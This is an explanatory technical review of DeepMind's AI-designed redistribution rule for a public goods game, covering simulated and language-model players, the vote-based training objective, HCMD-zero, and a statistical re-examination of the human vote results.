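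The two designers differed only in how their simulated players contributed, so Experiment 3 tests that part of the simulation. Overall, imitating people's contributions led to a more popular rule than this particular model of selfish learning did. The experiment doesn't test whether the method needs human voting data, because both designers used it.

The experiment also doesn't show why imitation worked better. The team suggests that modelling human cognitive biases may be important. But the virtual players also learn more slowly than the rational players, behave less predictably and have no direct access to the rule. Any of these differences could have mattered. A model of selfish players who learn slowly by trial and error might have done much better than the team's model of rational players.

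When everyone started with 10 coins, the two rules were practically tied (P = 0.617). Koster and colleagues suggest that rational models may describe people well when starting conditions are fair. The tie is weak evidence for this. When endowments are equal, there is no richer player to neglect, so a designer can do well by rewarding contributions, and it could learn to do so from either kind of simulated player.

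Tacchetti and colleagues also describe a designer trained only on simulated learners in the same kind of redistribution game. It found a rule that encouraged contributions, and the rule also worked for new groups of people playing for real money. Records of human play are therefore not always necessary, although encouraging contributions is probably easier than winning votes. The libertarian rule, for instance, encourages contributions and requires no training.

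### Language models as simulated players

Researchers can now also ask a large language model to play as a participant. The model can respond to a written description of a rule that nobody has tried, so it might spare mechanism designers thousands of pilot games. The results so far depend heavily on which model researchers use and what they tell it about the people it is supposed to imitate.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had language models play a game very close to DeepMind's, with four players, ten rounds and equal sharing at a return of 0.4 per point. The study compared them with published results for people, who typically contribute about 50% of their endowment in the first round and 15% in the last. Of the 11 models with complete results, eight came close to the human figure in the first round, but none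 did in the last. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three didn't change, and only one, which had started at just 15%, contributed less. Contributions from a much simpler program, which contributes when others do, fell from 48% to 7%.

Errors of this kind would be serious in a training population, because a designer trained with most of these models as players would wrongly learn that equal sharing doesn't harm cooperation.

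The models in this test were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The leading models are far more capable, but that doesn't necessarily make them more like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on records of experiments with more than 200,000 participants. The further training that turns a text-predicting model into a useful assistant consistently made models worse at predicting what people did. The average effect was small, but in Alibaba's Qwen models it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

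Telling the models a participant's age, nationality or education made almost no difference to how well they predicted that person's choices. Training the language model Centaur on records of human behaviour in psychology experiments did improve its predictions, even in tasks that were new to it, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This supports the DeepMind team's decision to learn from records of actual play.

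A language model can also reach a human-like result by different means. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared models with the people in Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment, who could choose a game with punishments and rewards. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.71 tokens, close to the human figure of 18.3. But people punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model preferred rewards. If a new rule made rewards expensive, the models and the people might well stop behaving alike.

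Careful instructions can improve the predictions. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) told a language model to reason about its opponent to varying depths, and used data from an earlier experiment to choose the mixture of instructions. They tested it on 1,500 new games with 4,500 people. In the average game, it gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the same model without instructions, and 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theoretic equilibrium. But each person played only once, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people adjust over ten rounds.

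Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, studied a problem closer to the DeepMind team's. They used data from 366 public goods games to predict how efficiently groups would cooperate in 250 later games with different players and designs. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 matches the results as well as another group of people would.

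Without any description of the players, the language model scored −1.0. When the researchers gave each simulated player a description of how sharply a real participant had cut contributions after others behaved badly, the score rose to 65.5. Adding all the other characteristics they had measured did not clearly improve it further. Descriptions from a different game, in which people made a single request for money, lowered the score to −68.0.

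A simulation that predicts behavior well overall may still not be accurate enough for designing rules. When Na and colleagues simulated the money-request games, their descriptions improved predictions of how often people made each request across many sets of payoffs, but made the predictions for each particular set worse. A mechanism designer needs accurate predictions for each set of payoffs, because it has to compare how people would behave under different rules.

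## Turning votes into a training goal

### How the virtual players vote

The virtual players also have to vote, because the designer's score is the number of votes its rule wins. In pilot games, Koster and colleagues found that the best predictor of a player's vote was relative payout, the payout divided by the player's endowment, so they built the voting formula on that quantity alone. For each player, add up the relative payouts from all ten rounds under rule A, do the same for rule B, and call the difference d. The player's chance of voting for A is then

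p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × d))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When the two sums are equal, d is 0 and the player is equally likely to vote either way. If a tail player with 4 coins receives 6 coins a round under A and 5.6 under B, the difference is a tenth of the endowment per round. Over ten rounds, d adds up to 1, and the player votes for A with 80% probability. The number 1.4 sets the steepness of the curve. According to the team, a wide range of other values led to a similar rule.

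The preprint doesn't give the statistics from the pilot games, but it reports regressions on the votes people cast later, in Experiments 2 and 3. These estimate how well each of three differences between the rules predicts a player's vote when the other two are held constant. The differences are in the player's relative payout, the player's payout in coins, and the group's total contributions. The table gives the t statistic for each, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 or below about −2 are statistically significant.

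| Rule competing with HCRM | Relative payout | Payout in coins | Total contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.7 | 1.93 | −0.3 |
| Libertarian | 2.45 | 3.72 | −1.7 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.15 | 5.31 | −1.5 |
| Rational mechanism | 3.41 | 1.29 | 0.16 |

Of the three, only relative payout predicted votes against all four rivals, which supports the formula. But payout in coins also predicted votes against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, with larger t statistics than relative payout. Koster and colleagues call relative payout the strongest predictor in every experiment. That may be true of the estimated effect sizes, which they show in a chart, but the t statistics don't support it.

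The two measures are hard to separate because, for players with the same endowment, one is a multiple of the other. The regression can only separate them by comparing players with different endowments. If both matter, an extra coin does more to win a poor player's vote than a rich player's, but the difference is smaller than the formula implies.

The regressions also show that something besides payouts influenced votes. Even with equal payouts and contributions, players tended to prefer HCRM to the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, although the formula predicts an even split. The team tried adding inequality within the group and other players' payouts to the formula, but those versions fitted the votes less well.

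### What the formula rewards

The voting formula partly determines what sort of rule the designer will find. The paper doesn't work out how, so the calculations below are inferences from the formula.

Suppose that the two rules are nearly tied for every player. The logistic curve is almost straight around d = 0, with a slope of 1.4 / 4 = 0.35. Out of four votes, the expected number for rule A is therefore about

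2 + 0.35 × (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)

In a (10, 2, 2, 2) group, an extra coin raises a 2-coin (tail) player's relative payout by 0.5 and the 10-coin player's by 0.1. Giving the coin to a tail player adds about 0.175 expected votes, five times the 0.035 it would add if the 10-coin player received it.

If the head player's contributions didn't depend on his payout, the designer would do best to give him nothing. But each coin he contributes adds 1.6 coins to the fund, worth 0.28 votes if the tail players receive them. Moving one coin of payout from a tail player to the head player loses 0.14 votes, so the designer gains by paying him that coin if it leads him to contribute at least half a coin more. How generously the rule treats the head player depends largely on how the virtual head players respond to payouts, so an error in imitating real head players could change the rule a great deal.

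When a vote is close to a tie, winning votes from these virtual players amounts to maximising the sum of everyone's relative payouts. That is a formula for what is good, which the team wanted to avoid giving the network. Unlike the AI Economist's score, which is productivity multiplied by equality, this formula is a claim about people's behaviour based on how they voted, so further votes can show that it is wrong.

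The straight-line approximation quickly becomes inaccurate as the difference between the rules grows. If d is 1, 2 or 3, the player votes for the better-paying rule with a probability of 80%, 94% or 98.5%. Even a d of 3 is only 30% of the player's endowment per round. Once a player is 98.5% likely to vote for the rival rule, paying him even less lowers the chance of winning his vote by at most 1.5 percentage points. Paying more to a player who already strongly prefers the designer's rule raises that chance equally little. Coins win the most votes when they go to players whose votes are still uncertain, so maximising votes may mean giving up a minority's votes altogether.

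This is less extreme in training because the virtual players' contributions vary randomly from game to game. A player who does worse on average under the designer's rule will sometimes do better under it, so paying that player can still win some votes.

The formula also ignores the coins that players keep. Suppose a head player contributes all 10 coins under one rule and gets 8 back, but contributes nothing under another rule and gets 2. His payout is higher under the first rule, but he ends each round with 8 coins instead of 12. Over ten rounds the first rule leaves him 40 coins worse off, yet the formula gives him a 99.98% chance of voting for it.

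This problem arises when one rule leads to much larger contributions, because the designer can then win a head player's simulated vote by getting him to contribute at a loss. If a player contributes the same amount under both rules, the difference in payouts equals the difference in returns, and there is no problem. Having virtual players imitate real ones may do little to prevent it. Imitation would help if real head players stopped contributing when they lost money by it, but in Experiment 1 their contributions under the liberal egalitarian rule didn't reliably fall in the unequal groups, even though contributing usually cost them money. The regressions provide little evidence on this, because they don't include players' returns.

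### Votes and majorities

Koster and colleagues describe their vote as a majoritarian election, but they trained the designer to maximise the expected number of votes. A rule's share of the votes doesn't determine how many groups it wins. With 100 groups of four, a rule that wins three votes in every group has 75% of the votes and a majority in all 100 groups. A rule that wins all four votes in 75 groups and none in the other 25 also has 75% of the votes, but it loses a quarter of the groups. A rule that wins three votes in each of 60 groups and none in the other 40 wins most groups with only 45% of the votes.

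Expected votes are the right goal for the ballot that the team used with real players, because each of the four votes added 25 percentage points to a rule's chance of being used in the final rounds. If the majority's choice had always won, a different way of dividing the fund would have given a rule a better chance of being used.

Suppose that each tail player has a 90% chance of voting for the designer's rule, the rich head player will almost certainly vote against it, and a coin toss settles ties. Raising any player's chance by one percentage point adds 0.01 expected votes. But it raises the chance of winning the group by about 0.5 points if that player is a tail player, and by only about 0.14 points if it is the head player, because the tail players usually agree and the head player's vote then rarely changes the result. In this case, a designer trained to win majorities would have less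 reason to satisfy the head player than one trained to win votes.

Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, modelled two parties that compete by promising to tax some groups and pay others. Voters care about their own consumption and about other things the parties stand for, but the parties are uncertain about those other preferences. Each party therefore has only some probability of winning a given vote, which rises as its promise becomes better for the voter than its opponent's. In the model, this probability can follow a logistic curve.

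Without this uncertainty, the competition may never settle. Whatever one party promises, the other can promise to take a little from one voter, divide it among everyone else and win every vote but one. The first party can then do the same. With enough uncertainty, a small change in a promise changes the expected vote only slightly, and the parties can reach an equilibrium, where both promise the same redistribution and neither gains by changing its promise.

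The DeepMind team needed a smooth curve for a related reason. If virtual players always voted for whichever rule paid them more, a small adjustment to the designer's rule would usually change no votes, and the training program could not compute which direction to adjust the rule.

Lindbeck and Weibull also showed that if party loyalties follow the same pattern throughout the electorate, competition for votes leads to the redistribution that maximises the sum of people's wellbeing from consumption, which is the utilitarian goal. If some groups lean towards one party and others towards its rival, both parties favour the groups with the weakest leanings, the swing voters. When poor voters lean one way and rich voters the other, people with middle incomes can end up with the most money.

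The DeepMind formula replaces wellbeing with relative payout, which gives the sum of relative payouts derived above. It omits the older model's important assumption that an extra unit of money matters less to people who already have a lot. That assumption pushes the parties towards equality. In the DeepMind formula, a given player's hundredth coin adds as much to d as the first. Lindbeck and Weibull also assume that redistribution does not affect incomes before tax, whereas in the investment game a bad rule can shrink the fund.

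A different assumption about how people vote leads to a different social goal. *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima* (Coughlin and Nitzan, 1981) showed that, in its model, competition for votes produces the policy that maximises a Nash-type social welfare function. Such functions typically multiply people's utilities instead of adding them.

The DeepMind team could have chosen a formula with a similar effect. Suppose a player's chance of voting for rule A were A's payout divided by the sum of the payouts under A and B. Near a tie, a 10% increase in any player's payout would then add about 0.025 votes. An extra coin would win more votes from a player with a low payout than from one with a high payout, and endowment would make no difference. Choosing a voting formula involves some of the same decisions as choosing a definition of social welfare, but researchers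 can check a voting formula against real votes.

Lindbeck and Weibull also compared parties that maximise expected votes with parties that maximise their chance of winning. The two goals give the same conditions for equilibrium if the parties are equally popular, at least approximately in a large electorate. If one party is more popular, aiming to win makes both parties favour that party's supporters more than aiming for votes would.

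*Equilibrium Equivalence with J Candidates and N Voters* (Patty, 1999) extended the comparison to any number of candidates. When every voter is equally likely to support each candidate, the two goals have the same equilibria, meaning positions that no candidate can improve by a small change. When voters lean one way or another, an equilibrium for one goal is almost never an equilibrium for the other. The DeepMind designer was trained to find the best reply to a fixed opponent, and rich and poor players could differ in how likely they were to support its rule. Patty notes that the two goals can have different best replies in such cases, even in a very large electorate. The rule that wins the most votes may therefore not be the one that wins the most groups.

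### The network that divides the fund

In each round, the designer receives 12 numbers: the endowment, contribution and relative contribution of each of the four players. It produces one score per player, z, and a function called softmax turns these scores into shares of the fund:

share of player i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄))

The shares are always positive and add up to 1, so the designer pays out the whole fund and can't add to it. It also can't pay a player exactly nothing, although it can make a player's share arbitrarily small.

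Koster and colleagues used a graph network, a type of neural network that treats its inputs as points joined by lines. Each player is a point, and a line connects every pair. The network first calculates a set of numbers for each line from information about the two players it connects. For each player, it then combines the numbers from that player's lines with the player's own information. It repeats both steps once and then produces the four scores.

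The network uses the same calculation for every player and every pair. If two players swap seats, their shares swap too, so the network can't learn to favour whoever is player 2. An ordinary network with 12 separate inputs would need many examples to learn to treat the seats alike. The network can still treat rich and poor players differently, because it receives their endowments.

The layer sizes in the paper imply that the designer has fewer than 10,000 weights, or adjustable numbers, which is very small for a neural network. It also has no memory of earlier rounds, so it always divides the fund in the same way when endowments and contributions are the same. It can't reward a player for a good record or treat a second low contribution more severely than the first. The team chose this limit to make the finished rule easier to understand, but a designer with memory might have won more votes.

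### One training step

The training program adjusts the designer's weights 10,000 times. For each adjustment, it simulates 512 ten-round games under the designer's current rule and another 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, the winner of the team's tournament. It pairs each game under one rule with a game under the other, and the voting formula gives the probability that each of the four virtual players prefers the designer's rule. This makes 2,048 simulated votes per adjustment.

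The tail players have 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 10 coins, and each endowment appears in an equal number of games. The experiments with people used only five of these endowments. The team included the other three because they helped prevent overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones.

To improve the designer, the program needs the gradient, which shows how the expected number of votes would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that increases votes. The gradient is difficult to calculate because a change in the rule affects votes both by changing how the current fund is divided and by changing what players contribute in later rounds.

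The weights' effect on the current division is easy to calculate with ordinary calculus, because the shares, payouts and voting probabilities all change smoothly with the weights. Contributions, however, are whole numbers that each virtual player draws at random. A slightly higher payout might raise the chance of contributing 8 coins from 30% to 31%, but a draw of 8 is still 8, so the program can't use calculus to trace the effect through the draw.

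The team solved this with a technique from a framework called stochastic computation graphs. The program takes the gradient of the following quantity:

S = J + ⊥(J) × Σ log p(⊥(c))

J is the expected number of votes for the designer's rule in a pair of games, calculated by adding up the four players' probabilities of voting for it. c is the contribution a virtual player made in a particular round, and p(c) is the probability that the player's network gave to that contribution. The sum covers all four players and rounds 2 to 10. It leaves out round 1 because players choose their first contributions before the rule has paid anybody. The symbol ⊥ means that the term in brackets is treated as a fixed number when calculating the gradient.

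The first term, J, covers the direct effect. It shows how to divide the existing fund to get more votes if contributions stay fixed. On its own, it would usually lead the designer to favour the tail players heavily, because near a tie a coin given to them gains more votes.

The second term covers the effect on later contributions. The gradient of log p(c) gives the change in earlier payouts that would make a player more likely to contribute the amount he did. The program multiplies this gradient by the number of votes in that game minus the average number across the 512 pairs. If the average is 2.0 votes and the rule wins 2.4 in one game, the weight is +0.4, and the program adjusts the rule to make the contributions in that game more likely. If the rule wins 1.7 votes in another game, the weight is −0.3, and the program makes that game's contributions less likely.

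One game is weak evidence because a rule may win votes for reasons unrelated to a particular contribution, but these coincidences largely cancel out over millions of games. If the designer tends to win more votes in games where the head player contributes a lot, the second term pushes the designer towards payouts that keep him contributing. The virtual players don't change during training, so the designer can influence them only through its payouts.

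Subtracting the average makes the estimate less noisy. Without it, nearly every game would have a positive weight, so the program would make even the contributions in bad games more likely, and larger updates from good games would have to outweigh that effect.

This method improves the rule in small steps, so it may stop at a rule that no small change can improve, even if a very different rule would win more votes.

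In simulation, the finished rule only narrowly beat its training opponent, winning between 51.0% and 51.9% of virtual votes depending on the endowments, according to the preprint. Its share of real players' votes varied much more. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, HCRM won 64.5% when everyone had 10 coins but just 43.5% in the (10, 2, 2, 2) groups, where its simulated share was 51.3%. Part of that variation is chance, but the simulated shares were almost no help in predicting where the rule would do well or badly.

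### HCMD-zero: competing against a copy

Besides data, the original method needed a strong rival rule and a voting formula from the researchers. Balaguer and colleagues developed HCMD-zero to do without both. HCMD stands for human-centred mechanism design, and the "zero" refers to how much knowledge of the game researchers must supply. The method repeats the following cycle:

1. Groups of four people play two ten-round games and vote for the one they would rather play again. Both games use the designer's current rule, but nobody tells the players this. In the first cycle, the rule is random.
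2. The team trains one model to predict contributions and another to predict votes, using the games from all cycles so far.
3. The designer competes against a copy of itself for the votes of these virtual players, and the training program adjusts it.
4. New players try the adjusted rule, and the cycle begins again.

Balaguer and colleagues also contrast this cycle with the original method, which they describe as modelling people once and for all. They overstate the contrast, because the data used to develop HCRM included games that people had played under its earlier versions.

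People don't play the same way twice, so even when two games have the same rule, one usually turns out better for a given player. Players' votes between the two games therefore show what kinds of outcome they like.

The vote model learns from these choices. To score a game, it takes the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players in all ten rounds (120 numbers), multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results. A logistic curve again converts the difference between the two games' scores into the player's chance of voting for each.

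Unlike the formula based on relative payouts, this model can take into account the coins a player gave up and what the others received. But it can only add weighted numbers, so it can't divide a payout by an endowment. If the payouts went in as plain coins, as the paper's description suggests, an extra coin affects a 2-coin player's vote as much as a 10-coin player's. The team nevertheless reports that the finished rule was similar to HCRM, based on charts of how the two divide the fund. Perhaps the five-to-one weighting in the original formula mattered less to the result than the arithmetic suggests.

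People never choose between two different rules, only between two games played under the same one. This is a weakness of the approach, because some people may dislike a rule in itself, for instance because it seems arbitrary, and their votes won't show that.

A rule competing against an identical copy of itself wins half the votes on average, so the training program changes one copy and keeps the other fixed. If the changed copy wins more than half the simulated votes, the change was an improvement. Programs have learned games such as Go in a similar way, by playing against themselves.

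This can go wrong if the versions beat one another in a cycle, so the team held a simulated tournament among all of them. Later versions won more votes against earlier ones, and there were no cycles. The team stopped after the seventh iteration because the gains had become negligible.

The seven iterations involved 1,656 people in 414 groups, with 42 to 101 groups per iteration. They produced 1,242 games, compared with the 4,809 pilot games used for HCRM. Balaguer and colleagues describe this as about a quarter of the data, but only 2,491 of the pilot games had four people throughout, and HCMD-zero used about half that number.

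Over the iterations, the rule became harsher towards players who contributed little. In one example, the three tail players each have 8 coins and contribute 2, while the head player contributes nothing. The rule after the fourth iteration gave the head player about 17% of the fund, the final rule gave 6.1%, and the liberal egalitarian rule would have given nothing. The final rule differs more from the liberal egalitarian rule in how it treats players who contribute a little. Balaguer and colleagues say it has a threshold below which it treats a contribution as free riding and gives nothing in return.

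The team then tested the final rule, HCMD-zero, on new players, who compared it with the liberal egalitarian rule. HCMD-zero won 54.3% of the votes, and at least half in each of the five endowment conditions. After accounting for the shared experience of players in the same group, the p-value was below 0.06, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper doesn't give the number of voters.

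HCRM had won almost the same share against this opponent, 54.5%, but with 1,744 votes, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. HCMD-zero may therefore be about as good as HCRM, but the evidence for it is weaker. Balaguer and colleagues didn't report a direct vote between the two, or a vote between HCMD-zero and either of the other standard rules.

Summaries of the result have been more confident. According to the abstract of the HCMD-zero paper, people consistently prefer its rules to "baseline alternatives", in the plural. Tacchetti and colleagues' 2025 review describes the resulting mechanism as more popular than "strong baseline social planning policies conceived by humans", without mentioning the p-value. The published vote compared the mechanism with only one such policy, and its lead was small and uncertain.

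HCMD-zero also requires people to play under every unfinished rule, starting with a random one, a practical drawback that the original method can partly avoid. This does little harm in a game played for a few pounds, but nobody could responsibly introduce a random tax system to see how people vote on it. Balaguer and colleagues accept that their method is suitable only where such experiments are safe. For real problems, they suggest ruling out harmful policies in advance or starting with a rule trained on simulated data.

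Both methods are also open to manipulation. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people may try to influence the result if they know their behaviour will be used as training data. In the investment game, for example, rich players could contribute nothing unless a rule paid them generously. The virtual rich players would learn to do the same, and the designer would then have to pay them more to keep the fund from shrinking.

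## Putting the rule to a vote

To find out whether people liked HCRM, Koster and colleagues had new players play under both it and a rival rule, then asked them to choose between the two.

### A session from start to finish

The team recruited players in the UK and the US over about eight months through Prolific Academic and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two platforms where people do short online tasks for pay. The players were in groups of four and played together live.

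Each session had 34 rounds. Players began with ten tutorial rounds under equal sharing, then played ten rounds under "referee A" and ten under "referee B". One referee was HCRM and the other was a rival rule, and the order varied between groups. The players then voted and played four final bonus rounds under one of the two referees. They knew from the end of the tutorial that they would vote and how the vote would work.

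Players could tell the referees apart only by a letter, a symbol and a colour. Nobody told them that an AI system had designed one of the rules, so their votes reflect their experience of the rules rather than their opinion of AI.

A bot replaced any player who twice ran out of time, and the team left groups with a bot out of the analysis of Experiments 2 and 3. The team also decided in advance how many people to recruit, so it couldn't stop recruiting when the results looked good.

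Each group compared HCRM with only one rival. The comparison with strict egalitarian was a little lopsided. That referee did not change the equal division, so its "before" and "after" charts were identical apart from the colour of the bars, and it may have looked useless. Players had also spent the tutorial under equal sharing, so by the time they voted they had played 20 rounds of it, during which contributions tend to fall, and only ten rounds of HCRM.

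### A lottery among four ballots

Koster and colleagues set each referee's chance of running the bonus rounds equal to its share of the group's four votes, so a referee with three votes had a 75% chance. Drawing one ballot at random and choosing the referee marked on it would give the same odds. Theorists call this procedure random dictatorship.

The team used a lottery because it left no opportunity for strategic voting, which means voting against one's real preference to get a better result. In a national election, for example, a supporter of a small party may vote for a larger one to keep out a third. In the lottery, each vote raises a referee's chance by 25 percentage points, however the other three players vote. Voting for the referee one likes less therefore only makes that referee more likely to be chosen.

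An ordinary majority vote would have had the same advantage. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, called a voting scheme strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misrepresenting his preferences. According to *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015), a majority vote between two alternatives meets this standard. Strategic voting becomes a problem for majority rule with three or more options, but the DeepMind players had only two.

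The lottery gives every player a reason to vote carefully. In a majority vote, a player can't change the result if the other three agree, so a careless vote makes no difference. The lottery also needs no tie-breaking rule when a group splits two to two.

The stakes were still small. Each vote changed a referee's chance of running four rounds by 25 percentage points, so on average it was worth one round's difference in payout between the two referees. If one referee paid a player 2 coins more per round than the other, voting for the wrong one cost the player about 2 coins. By comparison, a head player received 340 coins over the whole session.

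Unlike majority rule, a lottery can select the option with fewer votes. If a group voted three to one for HCRM, the rival still had a 25% chance of running the bonus rounds. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) notes that random dictatorship may fail to select an option that beats every other option in a majority comparison. Tacchetti and colleagues nevertheless write in their review that the study combined votes with "a simple majority rule". The study's headline results are totals of individual votes across all groups, so they don't use majority rule either.

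Honest voting was each player's best choice, as it would have been under majority rule, so anyone with the ballots could work out which rule would have won a majority vote in each group. Koster and colleagues don't report this count in the article or the preprint, but they have released the data.

### Four votes from one group

A single free rider can ruin ten rounds for everyone in the group, and all four players may then vote against the referee they had in those rounds. Four votes from one group are therefore weaker evidence than four votes from people in different groups.

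Suppose 60 groups of four vote unanimously for HCRM and 40 vote unanimously for a rival, so HCRM gets 240 of the 400 votes. If the votes were independent and the rules were equally popular, HCRM would do at least this well only about once in 25,000 experiments. But if the members of a group always vote alike, there are only 100 independent votes, and HCRM would win at least 60 of them about once in 35 experiments.

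The team accounted for this with a permutation test. For each group, a computer randomly either keeps the four votes as they are or reverses them all, so that three to one for HCRM becomes three to one for the rival. It then counts HCRM's total votes. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how much HCRM's total would vary by chance if neither rule had an advantage. Because the votes in a group always flip together, the test preserves the similarity between them.

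In the journal version, the P value is the proportion of these random totals that are at least as high as HCRM's real total. This one-tailed test checks only whether HCRM is more popular. A P value close to 1 means that HCRM did unusually badly.

### Experiment 2: three rivals

HCRM won a majority of the votes against each of the three standard rules. Koster and colleagues report that it won 513 of 776 votes (66.2%) against strict egalitarian, 450 of 740 (60.8%) against libertarian and 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) against liberal egalitarian, with P < 0.001 for all three results. The 66.2% is their figure, although 513 of 776 is closer to 66.1%.

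The preprint's supplement breaks the votes down by endowment:

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 84 of 148 (56.8%) | 92 of 148 (62.2%) | 162 of 372 (43.5%) |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 121 of 172 (70.3%) | 96 of 144 (66.7%) | 172 of 332 (51.8%) |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 93 of 148 (62.8%) | 91 of 156 (58.3%) | 191 of 328 (58.2%) |
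| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 99 of 144 (68.8%) | 92 of 160 (57.5%) | 186 of 364 (51.1%) |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 116 of 164 (70.7%) | 79 of 132 (59.8%) | 240 of 372 (64.5%) |
| All groups | 513 of 776 (66.1%) | 450 of 740 (60.8%) | 951 of 1,768 (53.8%) |

HCRM beat the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules in all five conditions. The main text gives its range against the strict egalitarian rule as 56.0% to 67.0%, while the table gives 56.8% to 70.7%, but HCRM wins either way.

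The liberal egalitarian column has a more important discrepancy. The main text reports 951 votes for HCRM out of 1,744, but the five conditions add up to 951 out of 1,768, so the correct share is probably 53.8%.

Other figures support the larger number. The team says that 4,776 people took part in Experiments 1 to 3. Subtracting the 756 players in Experiment 1 and the 736 in Experiment 3 leaves 3,284 for Experiment 2, which is the sum of 776, 740 and 1,768. The article's figure for Experiment 2 is 2,508, the sum of only 740 and 1,768, so it apparently leaves out the players who compared HCRM with equal sharing.

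The 24 missing votes would be the votes of six groups, and the team doesn't explain the difference. The journal issued a correction in August 2022, but it only fixed the order of Jan Balaguer's names (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, *Publisher Correction*). With the larger total, HCRM's lead falls from 158 votes to 134, which is still too large to attribute to chance.

### Where the closest rival won

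The main text combines the two most unequal conditions, (10, 2, 2, 2) and (10, 4, 4, 4). In these conditions, HCRM won 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule (P = 0.897), and Koster and colleagues conclude that the two rules were about equally good under the highest inequality.

HCRM was slightly ahead in the (10, 4, 4, 4) groups but lost by 162 votes to 210 in the (10, 2, 2, 2) groups, a difference that the combined figure does not show. If the votes were independent, a gap at least as wide as 162 to 210 in either direction would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time.

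The true probability is higher because players in the same group tend to agree, but probably not much higher. Treating the votes in the two combined conditions as independent would give a P value of about 0.92, close to the 0.897 from the team's permutation test. This result is also the worst of 15, so bad luck probably contributed to it. Even so, the liberal egalitarian rule was probably more popular in these groups.

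The main text also combines the (10, 6, 6, 6) and (10, 8, 8, 8) conditions, where HCRM won 54.5% of the votes overall. It won 58.2% in the first but practically tied in the second.

Most of HCRM's overall lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came from groups in which everyone started with 10 coins. In the four unequal conditions together, it won 711 of 1,396 votes (50.9%), only 13 more than half, which could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't show that people prefer HCRM to the liberal egalitarian rule when they start with unequal wealth, which is when redistribution matters most.

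With equal endowments, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, so the two tests in the bottom row of the table compare HCRM with the same rule. HCRM won 59.8% of the votes in one test and 64.5% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across both tests, it won 319 of 504 votes, or 63.3%. This is strong evidence that HCRM is more popular than giving players the proceeds of their own coins, at least when everyone starts with the same amount.

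The totals also don't show how many of the 442 groups in this contest HCRM would have won under majority rule. Its 951 votes against the liberal egalitarian rule could have been three votes in each of 317 groups and none in the rest. They could also have given it a majority in only 170 groups, with the rival winning the other 272 by three votes to one, though neither pattern is likely.

### How well the simulation predicted the votes

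Koster and colleagues also ran the same 15 contests with virtual players, and the table compares the results. The overall simulated shares are averages weighted by the number of real votes in each condition.

| Rival | Simulated share overall | Real share overall | Simulated range | Real range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 63.7% | 66.1% | 60.5% to 67.5% | 56.8% to 70.7% |
| Libertarian | 54.5% | 60.8% | 52.1% to 60.6% | 57.5% to 66.7% |
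| Liberal egalitarian | 51.5% | 53.8% | 51.0% to 51.9% | 43.5% to 64.5% |

The simulation correctly ranked the rivals and predicted that HCRM would beat each of them overall. This is useful because the team had relied on simulated votes to decide which rival would be hardest to beat. The simulation also predicted the right winner in 14 of the 15 conditions, though this is less impressive because it predicted a win for HCRM every time.

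The simulation was much worse at predicting the margins. It underestimated HCRM's overall vote share against the libertarian rule by about six percentage points. This fits the evidence from the team's regressions that players liked HCRM more than the libertarian rule for reasons other than their payouts, since the voting formula did not include those reasons.

Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the simulated vote share was 7.8 points too high for (10, 2, 2, 2) groups and 12.6 points too low for equal groups. With 372 votes in each condition, the standard error is about 2.6 points if the votes are independent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

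With errors of this size, a simulated lead of one or two points could easily have disappeared with real players, and in the most unequal groups it did. In the equal groups, HCRM's lead was much larger than the simulation predicted, so something the virtual players didn't capture must have helped it.

### The survey after the vote

After voting, but before the bonus rounds, players answered seven questions by choosing referee A or B. Three questions were about which referee would make everyone, the player personally or the majority better off. The other four were about which was fairer, better at encouraging collaboration, more lenient, and more transparent or predictable.

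Expected personal gain predicted votes best by far, with a t statistic of about 26. Answers to every other question except the one about leniency also predicted votes, with t statistics above 4. The team concludes that voting was mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested. When added to the team's statistical model, the survey answers also explained some of the preference for HCRM that payouts and contributions couldn't.

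The first half of that conclusion is convincing, and it supports the decision to have virtual players vote according to their own payouts. The second half is harder to establish from this survey. People answered just after voting, so some may have been justifying their vote. A player who liked a referee because it paid him well might also call it fair.

The answers about transparency suggest that this happened. Players rated HCRM as more transparent or predictable than the strict egalitarian referee, a result the team calls "perhaps incongruous". Equal sharing is about as predictable as a rule can be, and these players had already spent ten tutorial rounds under it. They may have been thinking of how much they would earn, which also depends on the other players' contributions. But they may simply have credited the referee they preferred with another good quality.

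### Experiment 4: human referees

The three standard rules are simple formulas, and a person who watches the players and responds to them might do better. In Experiment 4, a fifth participant acted as referee and divided the fund by hand in every round, earning £2 for each vote. Each group of four played ten rounds under its human referee and ten under HCRM, in varying order, and then voted. As before, the referees were anonymous to the players.

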